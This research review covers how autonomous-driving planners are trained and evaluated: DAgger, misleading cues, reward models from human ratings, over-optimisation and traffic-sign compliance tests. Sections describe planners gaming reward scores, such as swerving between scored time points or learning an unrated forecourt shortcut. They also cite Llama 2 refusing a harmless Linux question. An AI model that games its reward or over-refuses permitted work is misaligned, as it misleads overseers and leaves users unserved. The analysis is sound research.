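In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The planner drives, an expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action, and the planner trains on the old and new labels together. If the planner then errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations it gets into, and an expert could recover from any one mistake with at most $u$ bad decisions, the total number of bad decisions is at most about $u\,\varepsilon\,T$, which grows only in proportion to $T$. With $u=5$, the limit is 0.2 bad decisions for the short drive and 0.6 for the long one.

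Real driving is usually easier than the worst case. Gao and colleagues tested planners on long routes in the simulator Odyssey. Four of the planners passed only 33 to 56 per cent of turns but 87 to 91 per cent of equally long straight stretches. On a straight road, these planners usually steered back after drifting.

To find out what goes wrong in turns, the researchers started each turn from eight slightly different positions, headings and speeds. Most planners passed 23 to 41 per cent of the turns from some starts but failed the same turns from others. Ten metres before the junction, the failing drives were hard to tell from the successful ones, and they diverged only inside the junction. When the researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance, three planners failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, though only when the rotation was towards one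 side. An uncorrected error of 4 degrees moves a car 70 centimetres sideways over ten metres.

In the opposite experiment, the researchers took 71 failed turns and rotated each new plan by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2 degrees. The car then completed 36 of the turns, compared with three when the plans were rotated by the same angle in a random direction. The planners were therefore close to making many of these turns, but corrected too little once their own driving had put them slightly off course. One planner, garage, left a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2 to 3 per cent of its plans when it started from the human's positions, and in 12 per cent when it started from its own.

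Near-collisions show a similar gap in experience. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) examined SimLingo, a camera-based planner trained in the driving simulator CARLA. Near-collisions with other road users were far more common when SimLingo drove than in its training data, and collisions accounted for roughly 80 per cent of its failed routes. The expert that produced the data had seldom come close to a collision, so SimLingo had few chances to learn how to recover from such situations.

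### Misleading cues

A planner can also match the human driver's choices in the recordings for the wrong reason. Codevilla and colleagues described the standard example in 2019. A stationary car in the recordings usually stays stationary for the next moment because it is waiting at a light or in a queue. Its low speed predicts that it won't accelerate, but isn't the reason it stays still. Networks trained on such recordings linked low speed with not accelerating, so they sometimes stopped and failed to set off again.

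Planners still learn such cues. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, engineers at Toyota fine-tuned a planner on recordings of local driving and found that it slowed down when the car's current acceleration showed that the human driver had begun to brake. They confirmed this by changing the acceleration input while keeping the camera images fixed. To weaken the cue, they set the input to zero in half of the training samples and added noise to it in the rest.

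Removing an input would also remove any useful information it carries. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *DriveMLP* that Diffusion Planner loses nearly 10 points in closed-loop tests when it receives more information about the car's own motion. Their own planner, which learned by driving in a simulator, benefits from the same information. The input is evidently usable, and training on recordings seems to turn it into a shortcut.

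Ratings of the final trajectory can't easily reveal that a planner relies on a misleading cue. If a car stops smoothly behind another at a red light, the rater can't tell whether the planner responded to the light or to the brake lights ahead, so a high score reinforces whichever cue it used.

### From the plan to the wheels

A controller turns a trajectory's planned positions into steering, throttle and braking. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) shows that ordinary distance scores can miss plans whose positions are physically inconsistent, and that most of the inconsistencies lie in the middle of the trajectory. A plan can end in the right place and still be hard for the controller to follow. The paper's refined plans came first in a driving challenge in the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM, without retuning for that simulator.

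The controller can matter as much as the plan. When Gao and colleagues gave Odyssey a different type of controller, a planner they had trained passed half as many turns. A rater who scores a drawn trajectory doesn't see the controller.

The car also follows only the beginning of each plan before the planner makes a new one. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, each plan covers several seconds, but the car replans every 0.53 seconds. The paper measured how much each planner's speed in that first segment exceeded the car's current speed. The released planner's excess was 0.18 m/s on average. Imitation of local driving raised this to 0.64 m/s, and a later reward for good whole trajectories left it at 0.70 m/s. If nothing in the scene made the planner slow down, seven replans at that rate would add nearly 5 m/s in under four seconds.

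Such an error barely changes the score for whole trajectories. When the engineers made the first segment of a human trajectory 1 m/s faster and left the rest unchanged, the score changed by less than 0.001 on average. Most of the excess speed in this case came from imitation, as the critics would expect, and feedback on complete plans did not remove it.

### Behaviour that feedback rarely gets to score

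The strongest argument for the critics' view is arithmetic. Tuning leaves a probability of zero at zero, and even rare behaviour is a problem in practice, because reinforcement learning can only reward what the planner generates. If a behaviour has probability $p$ and the planner generates $K$ trajectories for a scene, the chance that at least one of them shows it is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

| Probability in the base model | Chance in a group of 8 | Chance in a group of 64 |
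|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% |

Suppose the planner gives way to a bus pulling out in one of every thousand trajectories. If it generated eight trajectories per scene in one pass through a set as large as Waymo's 479 rated scenes, and every scene had such a bus, it would give way in only about four scenes. In the other scenes, the reward could only separate trajectories that all fail to give way.

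If the courteous plan appears and scores well while the other seven plans share a lower score, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. But with the usual clipping at 20 per cent, its probability can rise only from 0.001 to about 0.0012 before the planner generates new samples. Raising it to one half would take more than 30 such increases.

The calculation treats each scene separately, but a network that learns to give way in one scene may also do so in others. Engineers can also avoid the problem by prompting the planner for different intentions, as Lu and colleagues did, by putting a trajectory from another source into a preference pair, or, most simply, by showing the planner a good example to imitate.

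Missing information is harder to correct. An expert program in a simulator may brake for a car that the planner's cameras can't see, and the planner then learns from that label to brake for no visible reason. Zhong and colleagues therefore made their expert ignore road users outside the planner's field of view. The tuned planner successfully completed 73.5 per cent of test routes with this restriction and 69.9 per cent without it. Waymo's raters create the same problem when they judge from a map that the planner doesn't receive.

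### Unfamiliar images or the wrong objective

Compounding errors, misleading cues and controllers all help to explain why planners do worse in closed loop than in open loop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, divide the gap into observation shift and objective mismatch:

$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}=J(\pi^{\text{source}})-J(\pi^{\text{target}})\qquad\quad \Delta_{\text{obj}}=J_{k^*}(\pi_{\text{CL}})-J_{H}(\pi_{\text{OL}})$$

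In both, $J$ is the long-run reward from driving. Observation shift, $\Delta_{\text{obs}}$, is the reward a planner loses when the same scene looks different, for example when it trained on real photographs but is tested on computer graphics. Objective mismatch, $\Delta_{\text{obj}}$, compares a planner trained for closed-loop driving, which replans after the best number of steps, $k^*$, with one trained on recordings, which carries out its whole plan of $H$ steps.

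Zhao and colleagues found that observation shift severely damaged planning, but they could undo much of the damage by adjusting the network's internal representation of the images. Once a simulated drive lasted longer than a single plan, the loss from objective mismatch grew sharply and open-loop scores became much worse predictors of closed-loop scores. They conclude that objective mismatch is the main cause of the gap. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* also supports this conclusion, since three planners made almost the same errors on reconstructed images as on the original photographs.

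The evidence doesn't establish what percentage each cause contributes, because the two quantities come from different experiments. The split also depends on how the causes are defined. Zhao and colleagues count the unfamiliar positions a planner drives itself into as part of objective mismatch, whereas *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* counts the views from such positions as an observation problem.

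Zhao and colleagues propose a repair that leaves the planner's weights unchanged. Besides adjusting the image, it rescores the planner's candidate trajectories over the period the plan covers, and keeps the previous plan unless a new one scores better. In simulated traffic that reacts to the car, the driving scores of three planners rose from 45.3 to 62.7, from 31.9 to 54.0 and from 60.0 to 79.1 out of 100. Much of the improvement came from the rescoring, so the base models had often generated better trajectories than the ones they selected. This weakens the claim that imitation fails to teach the right behaviour at all.

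### Repairs that are themselves post-training

Defenders of post-training can accept most of the diagnosis and still point out that several of the best fixes are applied after the base model is finished, by training the planner on its own driving.

Gao and colleagues started from the lane-keeping network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that isn't designed for turns at junctions. They froze the part that processes images and trained the remaining 5 per cent of the weights in two stages. The first stage used recordings of human drivers. In the second, the planner drove in the simulator AlpaSim, and software labelled each position the planner reached with a path back to the human driver's trajectory.

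| Simulator | Original network | After both stages | Recorded human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim | 19% | 76% | 100% |
| Odyssey | 11% | 56% | 89% |
| HUGSIM | 3% | 47% | 88% |

On AlpaSim, the recordings raised the share of turns passed to 51 per cent and the planner's own driving raised it to 76, so ordinary imitation of relevant examples accounted for more than half of the gain. When the researchers left out the labels from the planner's own positions, the planner passed 9 to 15 percentage points fewer turns on the three simulators. The visual network needed no retraining, which suggests that it already extracted most of what the planner needed to turn.

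They then tried to fix the remaining failures by pushing the car off its line at junctions and training the planner on the labelled path back. The planner recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a control trained equally long without the new data. But it passed no more ordinary turns than the control on any of the three simulators. It had come to rely too heavily on the route input, which on Odyssey could be metres off at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns it had driven cleanly before, the planner now managed two with the supplied route and 11 with an accurate one. Later training can therefore teach a planner to rely on a new misleading cue, and errors that engineers invent may not resemble the ones a planner makes.

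Zhong and colleagues show that the labels matter as much as the situations. They let SimLingo drive in CARLA and recorded the two seconds before and after each failure. An expert program then labelled these recordings with the actions SimLingo should have taken. About 30 per cent of the pre-collision labels from a widely used expert would still have led to a collision, because that expert braked in its lane even when only swerving would help. Their own expert also considers paths to the side, and in a separate run it takes over when braking alone is no longer enough but a safe path remains.

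After training on about 51,000 such samples, the planner's success rate on short routes rose from 67.3 to 73.5 per cent. On routes about ten times as long, its driving score doubled from 22 to 44, and its success rate in unfamiliar scenarios rose from 55 to 66 per cent. Ordinary DAgger, with the standard expert and simpler takeover rules, reached only 66.7 per cent on the short routes, no better than the untuned planner. Yet the standard expert was the better driver, succeeding on 92 per cent of those routes compared with 82 per cent for the new one. Because the comparison changed both the expert and the takeover rule, it can't show how much each mattered, but it does show that collecting the planner's own mistakes isn't enough by itself.

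*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* keeps the base planner frozen. It rotates, shortens or slightly disturbs the planner's trajectories, simulates the results, and uses them to train an adapter and a value model. The adapter proposes corrections to the base plan, and the value model estimates the long-run outcome in terms of route, lane position, collisions and speed. During driving, the value model is used to pick the best of 20 candidates. The planner UniAD improved from 19.4 to 66.4 out of 100 in the scenes that supplied the training data, and from 22.2 to 60.9 in scenes from another city. In the other city, UniAD also scored 60.9 with the value model alone, so most of the gain there seems to come from picking the plan with the best estimated long-run outcome.

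### Whether the stage matters

These results suggest that the stage of training matters less than which situations the planner trains on and the signal it receives in them. *Beyond the Benchmark* tests this most cleanly because it holds the stage and the scoring formula fixed. The engineers tuned a released planner by imitation on one recorded 13-kilometre drive through a city centre, then applied reinforcement learning in different ways. One version scored each complete plan. Another let the planner carry out the first half-second, replan and repeat, and scored the resulting drive with the same formula. The final version also rewarded changes of speed within the range of human drivers.

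| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | At-fault collisions | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Imitation of local driving | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Imitation, then reward for whole plans | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | 8.9% |
| Imitation, then reward for executed driving | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| The same, with the human speed range | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

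Scoring the executed drive instead of the plan raised the success rate by 16 percentage points, even though the open-loop score fell. The scoring formula had terms for red lights, stop signs and pedestrian crossings, yet rule violations increased when the engineers used it to score whole plans. During training, the camera images came from the recording, and only the car's own motion depended on the planner's choices. This method took 0.9 seconds per drive and worked at least as well as generating new images with a video model, which took 17 seconds.

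The test used only 90 four-second events, half of them chosen because the released planner failed there in open loop. A video model generated the camera images, and no planner in the comparison drove on a real road. When the engineers repeated the experiment on the public NAVSIM data, the differences nearly disappeared. Imitation alone scored 88.3 per cent, rewarding whole plans 89.6 and the full method 90.9, so rewarding whole plans is not always harmful.

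Canevaro and colleagues get a similar result without any later stage. They trained a small network from scratch in a simulator, rewarding it for staying close to the recorded human's position and speed as it drove. It scored 86.5 out of 100 on a nuPlan test with reactive traffic, while the same network trained by plain imitation scored 32.4. Both versions learned from human driving, but only the first was trained on the situations its own errors led to. However, a small network trained by plain imitation is a weak baseline. When the same method was applied to networks adapted from three stronger imitation planners, scores rose by only 1.3 to 5.3 points. The planner also receives a map and the positions of other road users, so it doesn't have to interpret camera images.

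The base model still affects what later training can achieve. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, the full method reached only 84.8 per cent when the engineers skipped the imitation of local driving, and the car stalled in 14 per cent of events. The critics are right that feedback alone does poorly from a bad starting point, but in this case the engineers remedied that with more imitation training after the planner's release.

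For top-down alignment, it matters which situations raters judge. Waymo's raters score alternatives that begin where a human driver was, so their scores are of little use for judging a car that has drifted half a metre off line. Raters could judge the planner's own drives instead, and the fine-tuning that Ullrich and colleagues propose takes place in simulation, where the planner's own actions would determine the situations it meets. But the closed-loop studies relied on automatic signals such as collisions, road edges, simple traffic rules and distance from a human path, and none asked people whether the car had behaved lawfully or considerately. Zhong and colleagues used more labelled samples to tune one planner than the total number of judgements Helou and colleagues collected in their study. A planner that changes during training also keeps producing new situations to judge, so a reward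 model would have to score most of them.

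## Whether a planner tuned on ratings still does what the raters meant

Raters can judge only a small part of what a planner does, so a formula or a reward model scores the rest, and tuning teaches the planner to raise that score. If the score differs from what the raters meant, the car can drive worse by their standards even as its score improves. Imitation already teaches a planner to copy people, which is not the same as driving well, and feedback can add a second mismatch between the score and the norm it is supposed to measure.

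*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes this problem for language models tuned on human feedback. Nothing in the mathematics guarantees that a higher reward means a better model, though developers usually assume it does. In one of the paper's examples, the chat model Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program.

What the raters meant can get lost between the ratings and the reward model, between the reward model and the planner, or between the planner and the final test. Suppose raters want cars to leave cyclists plenty of room. If the plans that left more room were also slow, the reward model may learn to reward slowness. A planner tuned on that reward may then crawl behind every cyclist and never pass. If the final test checks only for collisions, that planner will still score well.

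Direct preference optimisation merges the first two links, but Lambert and Calandra point out that developers must still choose the right preference data and the right final test.

### From ratings to a reward model

Reward models for language typically agree with 60 to 75 per cent of the human choices kept back for testing, according to Lambert and Calandra. *DriveCritic*, by Song and colleagues, offers a similar check for driving by examining the extended NAVSIM score, a formula that includes traffic lights and lane keeping. The lane-keeping term drops to zero if the car stays more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds. Recorded human drivers met this lane-keeping requirement in only 87 per cent of test scenes, often because they had moved over to pass a stopped vehicle. A planner tuned on the formula would lose points for the same sensible manoeuvre.

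The researchers then compared the formula with one author's choices between pairs of trajectories. It agreed with the author on 41.4 per cent of the 1,166 test pairs, which is worse than chance. But they had picked pairs where they expected the formula to go wrong, so this figure doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary traffic. A vision-language model they trained as a critic agreed with the author on 76.0 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent for GPT-5 without special training.

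The researchers labelled the critic's 4,564 training pairs without having people judge each one. They automatically marked the human driver's trajectory as better in 2,626 pairs, and GPT-5 labelled the rest. In the test set, the author preferred the human driver's trajectory in 912 pairs, or 78 per cent, so a critic that only recognised the human's trajectory and always chose it would have scored higher than the trained one. The trained critic may understand the scenes better than that, but its accuracy can't prove it. Its choice also changed on 18 per cent of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories.

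A reward model is also less reliable for behaviour that is missing from its training data. *Diffusion-ES* (2024) notes that learning a reward from the nuPlan dataset is difficult because the recordings contain no serious traffic violations. A model trained on them would have to extrapolate from other behaviour to score running a red light.

### When a higher reward means worse driving

Over-optimisation is training so hard on a stand-in score that the score rises while the behaviour it stood for gets worse. The tuning formula, in which a smaller $\beta$ means stronger tuning, shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model approaching a stop sign stops half the time, rolls over the line almost half the time, and once in a thousand times avoids the sign by cutting across a petrol station forecourt. The reward model correctly gives stopping 1.39 and rolling 0, but no rater has scored the forecourt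 plan, and the reward model wrongly gives it 4.

| $\beta$ | Average reward | Stops | Rolls over the line | Cuts across the forecourt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 66% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.17 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 3.96 | 1% | 0% | 99% |

The average reward rises at every step, but lawful stopping improves at first and then almost disappears. An engineer who watched only the reward would choose the last row. The reward would not reveal the problem even if the reward model were right about every plan the raters had seen.

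Something similar happened during the development of EvaDrive, a planner tuned on separate rewards for safety, comfort and progress. Jiao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *EvaDrive*, tried letting training set the weights of these rewards, but training shifted them towards whatever reduced the loss most easily, and the planner's trajectories lost their variety. The researchers went back to setting the weights by hand.

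*To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that tunes a planner on a stand-in that doesn't involve ratings. The method adapts the planner to a new area by making its sampled trajectories for each scene agree with one another, on the theory that agreement indicates confidence. Over ten rounds, disagreement fell from 40.6 to 0.0095, but the planner's average sideways offset from its starting lane, which the researchers wanted to reduce, rose from 4.11 metres after the first round to 5.09 after the last. In another run, the method achieved a low offset of 3.37 metres, but the planner had begun to produce much the same trajectory whatever the scene.

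### Two loopholes in Waymo's rater score

Waymo's rater feedback score compares a plan with up to three rated trajectories, at three seconds and at five. Lu and colleagues identified two ways for a planner to exploit the score during reinforcement learning. Because the score depends only on those two moments, a plan could swerve towards a cyclist at four seconds and return to the rated path by five without lowering its score. The score also counts only the best match among the rated trajectories, so a planner can learn whichever high-scoring path is easiest to match in the training scenes.

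They changed the reward used in training to close both loopholes. It scored the plan at every whole second from one to five, and it replaced the best match with a weighted sum:

$$\widetilde R_a=\sum_p w_p\,y_p\,d_{p,a},\qquad w_p=\frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}$$

Here $y_p$ is the raters' score for trajectory $p$, and $d_{p,a}$ measures how close the plan is to that trajectory at time $a$, where 1 means close enough. The setting $\tau$ determines how strongly the sum favours the best-rated trajectory. The planner can't influence the weights $w_p$, because they depend only on the ratings.

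Suppose the raters gave 10, 6 and 4, and $\tau$ is 0.3. A plan that matches only the best trajectory scores 6.8, and one that matches only the second scores 1.2. Waymo's version would give them 10 and 6, so the new reward pushes the planner much harder towards the best option. It can also encourage compromise. If the raters gave 10 each to waiting and going, and 4 to a third option, a plan that matches only waiting or only going scores 4.6, while one that stays close to both scores 9.2.

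Lu and colleagues tested each change on 100 scenes that they had kept out of tuning, using Waymo's original score.

| Reward used in training | Best score on the 100 scenes |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 7.696 |
| Waymo's score, unchanged | 7.990 |
| Five points in time, best match | 7.965 |
| Two points in time, weighted sum ($\tau=1$) | 8.147 |
| Five points in time, weighted sum ($\tau=1$) | 8.130 |
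| Five points in time, weighted sum ($\tau=0.3$) | 8.211 |

The weighted sum brought nearly all of the improvement, and the extra points in time slightly lowered the score in both direct comparisons. The lower score isn't evidence against the extra points, because the test still measures the plan only at three and five seconds and can't show whether the planner used to swerve in between or whether the extra points stopped it. The researchers used the score on the same 100 scenes to decide when to stop training, so the best figures are probably slightly too high.

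Some of their planners improved in training without getting better elsewhere. One version drew all its trajectories for a scene from a single predicted intention, such as turning left. Its score on the training scenes kept rising, to 8.156, while its score on the other scenes fell from a peak of 7.864. Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the planner may instead have memorised the 338 training scenes. A planner that exploited the unscored moments would also score well on new scenes, which have the same loophole. Curious-VLA, another planner they tuned, gained 1.33 points on the full set of scenes, most of which it had trained on, but only 0.15 on the 100 new ones.

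### Safety rewards with a hard edge

Many norms are all-or-nothing, such as not hitting anyone or stopping before the line. These norms are awkward for tuning methods that use the slope of the reward to decide how to adjust a trajectory. Let $d$ be the gap in metres between the car and an obstacle, negative if they overlap. An exact safety reward is 1 when $d$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If a plan overlaps a pedestrian by half a metre, moving it ten centimetres away leaves the reward at 0, so the slope is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the plan.

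Engineers can smooth the edge by using $\sigma(d/k)$, where a larger $k$ makes the transition more gradual. With $k=0.5$, the gradient clearly moves the bad plan away from the pedestrian. But a plan that hits by ten centimetres now scores 0.45 and one that misses by ten centimetres scores 0.55, so the reward barely separates an injury from a near miss. With $k=0.02$, the two scores are 0.007 and 0.993, which is close to the truth, but the gradient for the plan that overlaps by half a metre is practically zero.

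Li, Javanmardi and colleagues call this trade-off between exactness and a usable slope a "no-go result" in *Learning Diffusion Planners from World Feedback*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They work with diffusion planners, which start from random noise and refine it into a trajectory. They found the conflict by building a version of nuPlan's closed-loop scoring that reproduces the official score exactly and has slopes a planner can train on. They propose combining a smooth approximation of the overall score with an exact penalty for safety margins. Across eight driving domains, the closed-loop gains from their tuning were no larger than the differences between training runs that started from different random numbers.

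The abstract of *Learning Diffusion Planners from World Feedback* on the first author's website makes a separate, stronger claim that, under standard assumptions, fine-tuning has no stable point at which to settle if the reward is continuous and is zero for exactly the safe trajectories. The trade-off is safer to rely on. The stronger claim is also narrower than the name "no-go" suggests, because it covers only continuous rewards. Methods such as GRPO need only the scores of sampled trajectories, not the slope of the reward, so they can also use discontinuous rewards. *Non-differentiable Reward Optimization for Diffusion-based* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train diffusion planners directly on collisions and on reaching the goal.

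The feedback in the workshop paper came from simulators and vehicles rather than people. Waymo's rater scores don't jump at a single threshold. The trade-off would return if engineers asked raters for a separate yes-or-no judgment of legality and tuned the planner by following the gradient of that judgment.

### High scores and failed routes

The last link is between the tuned planner and the test. NAVSIM v1 scores a single four-second plan in traffic that doesn't react to the car, so Yang and colleagues regard the test as open-loop. In Bench2Drive, the planner drives whole routes in the CARLA simulator, among vehicles that do react. Its success rate is the share of routes the car finishes in time without a traffic violation. Its driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for violations. Yang and colleagues list results on both tests for three tuned planners.

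| Planner | NAVSIM v1 score | Bench2Drive success rate | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 40.45% | 64.96 |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 30.62% | 62.02 |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 57.73% | 78.84 |

Of the three planners, AutoVLA has the lowest NAVSIM score and by far the best results on Bench2Drive. Three planners are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in much more than their tuning. AutoVLA uses a vision-language model with three billion parameters, while EvaDrive uses a small image network. The benchmarks also differ, since NAVSIM uses real photographs and Bench2Drive uses computer graphics.

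The drop from 94.9 to 40.45 looks dramatic partly because the two numbers measure different things. A planner that handled each four-second stretch correctly 98 per cent of the time would complete only 40 per cent of three-minute drives without a mistake. The table also omits the planners before tuning, so it can't show whether feedback widened the gap. EvaDrive's reward model learned from simulator measurements, so its result is weak evidence about human raters in particular.

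The parts of EvaDrive's NAVSIM score are more revealing. *FPD-Drive* (2026) lists the recorded human drivers at 94.8, just below EvaDrive.

| | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| EvaDrive, aggressive setting | 98.9 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| EvaDrive, conservative setting | 98.9 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 90.5 | 93.5 |

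EvaDrive outscores the human drivers by making more progress, although it does worse on all three safety measures. Few raters would call that better driving. Yang and colleagues warn that a combined score can rise in this way through gains on an easy component. By autumn 2026 several planners had scored between 94.6 and 94.9, so the combined score no longer separates the best ones.

A before-and-after comparison gives better evidence that open-loop tests can mislead. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a planner on three cities and tested it in a fourth. In Singapore, its average sideways offset in open loop improved by 35 per cent, from 8.64 to 5.60 metres. But its closed-loop score fell from 0.858 to 0.598 out of 1, and its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Closed-loop scores fell in all four cities when each was used as the test city, although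 one of the falls was within the range of chance. The tuning used the planner's ordinary imitation loss rather than ratings, but a team that tuned on ratings and checked only the open-loop figure would miss the same kind of failure.

### How well the safeguards work

Defenders of tuning can reply that engineers know about these failures and have ways to limit them, such as scoring more of what the car does. Lu and colleagues scored extra points in time, a sensible precaution with no measured benefit so far. Scoring the driving the car carries out has stronger support, because it led to far fewer at-fault collisions in *Beyond the Benchmark* than scoring whole plans did.

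Replacing hard safety cut-offs with gradual ones can also help. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) did this when training simulated road users in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, and could then adjust how safely these drove much more effectively. They recommend also checking that the movement is physically plausible, because a simulated driver can score well on safety by stalling.

Separate safety gates prevent high scores on other criteria from offsetting danger. *OWMDrive* (2026) applies a fixed penalty during reinforcement learning to any sampled plan that causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, even if it is the best of its group. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) reports closed-loop results for a rule-aligned version of an existing planner. On a set of hard scenes, the collision score rose from 86.95 to 92.10 while progress fell from 92.65 to 90.07, and the overall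 score improved slightly. On a more general set, the collision score also rose, but the loss of progress lowered the overall score from 82.70 to 81.37. Many people would accept that loss of progress for a better collision score, even though it lowered the overall score.

A gate can also operate while the car is driving. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) notes that filters that correct each steering or braking command can do so without accounting for the longer-term plan, and can make the car overcautious. In training or on the road, a gate covers only what someone has written into it. Gates against collisions are common, but a gate for traffic law would need the law written as formal rules, which advocates of written rules already propose.

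Limits on drift from the base model reduce over-optimisation, as the forecourt example shows, but they also preserve the base model's bad habits. They don't always work, since Lu and colleagues used a small penalty of this kind in the version whose score fell on new scenes. The kind of limit also matters. When Li and colleagues tuned a planner with rewards on 20 scenes from a new area, mixing in scenes from the original areas protected its old behaviour far better than penalising large changes to the network's weights. The weight penalty gave the lowest offset on unfamiliar maps, at 4.0 metres, but offsets in the four original areas grew by 38 metres in total. Mixing in 200 original scenes cut that growth to 0.9 metres, with an offset of 6.9 metres on the unfamiliar maps. These were all open-loop measurements.

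The most direct remedy is to have raters score what the tuned planner does. They will then see the forecourt plan as soon as it becomes common, and the next reward model can learn that it is bad. Lambert and Calandra describe this cycle for chat models, where developers retrain reward models on data from users. Yang and colleagues find that driving researchers still mostly collect feedback once and use it for a single round of tuning. Lu and colleagues, for example, judged their tuned planner with the old ratings and did not show its new trajectories to raters. Li Auto's annotators judged a tuned planner's own trajectories, but only for how aggressive they looked.

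## Whether fine-tuning produces obedience to traffic law

Traffic law should be the easiest norm to test, because a computer can often decide whether a drive broke a rule, but most driving benchmarks check only a few legal rules. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests whether planners obey traffic signs, and compares a planner before and after fine-tuning. The tuned planner obeyed the signs far more often, but it had also gained a new input, and it learned from examples of lawful driving rather than from ratings.

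### A test built around 34 signs

The researchers took 34 signs from the Russian traffic code, which follows an international convention, and wrote an automatic checker for each. Most of the signs have equivalents elsewhere, from 84 per cent in France to all in Turkey. Some signs share a rule or only end a restriction, so the 34 signs produce 29 types of scenario. Six types concern priority (such as giving way at a roundabout), four speed, eight obstacles and reserved lanes, and eleven routing (such as no-entry signs and banned turns).

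Each scene gives the planner an incentive to break one rule. In scenes about giving way, a line of cars on the main road sets off just as the planner's car reaches the junction. In routing scenes, two roads lead to the destination and a sign forbids the shorter one. Smirnova and colleagues placed the signs on real Moscow road layouts. They built 29,000 scenes and reserved 5,800 for testing, 200 of each type, on maps that do not appear in the training scenes.

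A planner succeeds only if it reaches the destination without breaking the rule. If a car crashes before reaching a no-entry sign, it hasn't broken the rule, but that isn't evidence that it would have obeyed the sign.

The researchers tested 17 planners. Eight were standard planners, and another eight were the same planners with hand-written constraints that take effect near a sign, such as hard braking before a stop line. The last was a fine-tuned version of PlanT-2, a planner originally trained by imitation.

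### Before and after tuning

The standard planners succeeded in only 2.9 to 9.0 per cent of scenes, although they usually reached the destination. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, arrived in 73.7 per cent of scenes, but only about one arrival in 25 was lawful. Only three of the eight planners are learned, so these figures are not a survey of learned planners. The other five are versions of a hand-written formula for following the car in front, and all five did better than the learned planners.

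| Type of rule | Best standard planner | PlanT-2 before tuning | PlanT-2 after tuning | PlanT-2 with hand-written constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 18.6% | 5.8% | 57.2% | 82.6% |
| Speed | 34.6% | 29.8% | 96.2% | 98.0% |
| Obstacles | 3.7% | 0.7% | 90.8% | 79.6% |
| Routing | 1.1% | 1.1% | 58.4% | 38.8% |
| All 29 types | 9.0% | 5.9% | 72.3% | 67.3% |

Tuning nearly solved the speed and obstacle scenes, but priority and routing remained much harder, for different reasons. The tuned planner complied with the sign in 96.6 per cent of all test scenes and broke the rule in the other 198. Pedestrian crossings and roundabouts, where the car has to judge what other people will do, produced more than a third of the violations, and compliance with those two rules was only about 81 per cent.

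In another 1,430 scenes, almost a quarter of the total, the car broke no sign's rule but failed to arrive. In the clearest case, the planner never disobeyed the sign but succeeded in only 36 per cent of the scenes, colliding in 37.5 per cent and leaving the road in 28.5 per cent. Smirnova and colleagues therefore describe the remaining errors as mainly navigational. That fairly describes what the network has learned about signs, but a car that leaves the road has usually broken some other law, which the sign's checker does not test for.

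The 96.6 per cent changes little when these unfinished drives are left out, even though some of the cars may have crashed before they could break a traffic law. Across all scenes combined, the tuned planner arrived in 74.8 per cent and arrived lawfully in 71.9 per cent, so about 96 per cent of its completed drives were lawful.

Conventional scores would not have shown how badly the original planners obeyed signs. Across the eight standard planners and the tuned one, the rank correlation between an ordinary driving score and the joint success rate was −0.20, so planners with higher driving scores tended to drive slightly less lawfully. Planners that collided less tended to succeed more, except in the routing scenes, where turning into a forbidden street does not necessarily cause a crash. The exact correlations are unreliable because there were only nine planners, five of them closely related.

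### Missing information or a wrong objective

A planner may break a rule because it can't tell that the rule applies, or because nothing in its training made obeying the rule worthwhile. Better feedback can correct the second fault but not the first. If $o$ is what the planner observes and $a$ is what it does, the highest compliance that any training can achieve in that situation is

$$C_{\max}(o)=\max_a P(a\ \text{is lawful}\mid o)$$

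Suppose a planner must choose between two streets that look the same to it. The left street is closed in half of all scenes and the right street in the other half, but the planner's inputs don't include the no-entry sign. Then $C_{\max}$ is 50 per cent, and rating the planner's choices more carefully can't raise it. If the planner receives the sign, $C_{\max}$ rises to 100 per cent, but whether it obeys the sign depends on its training.

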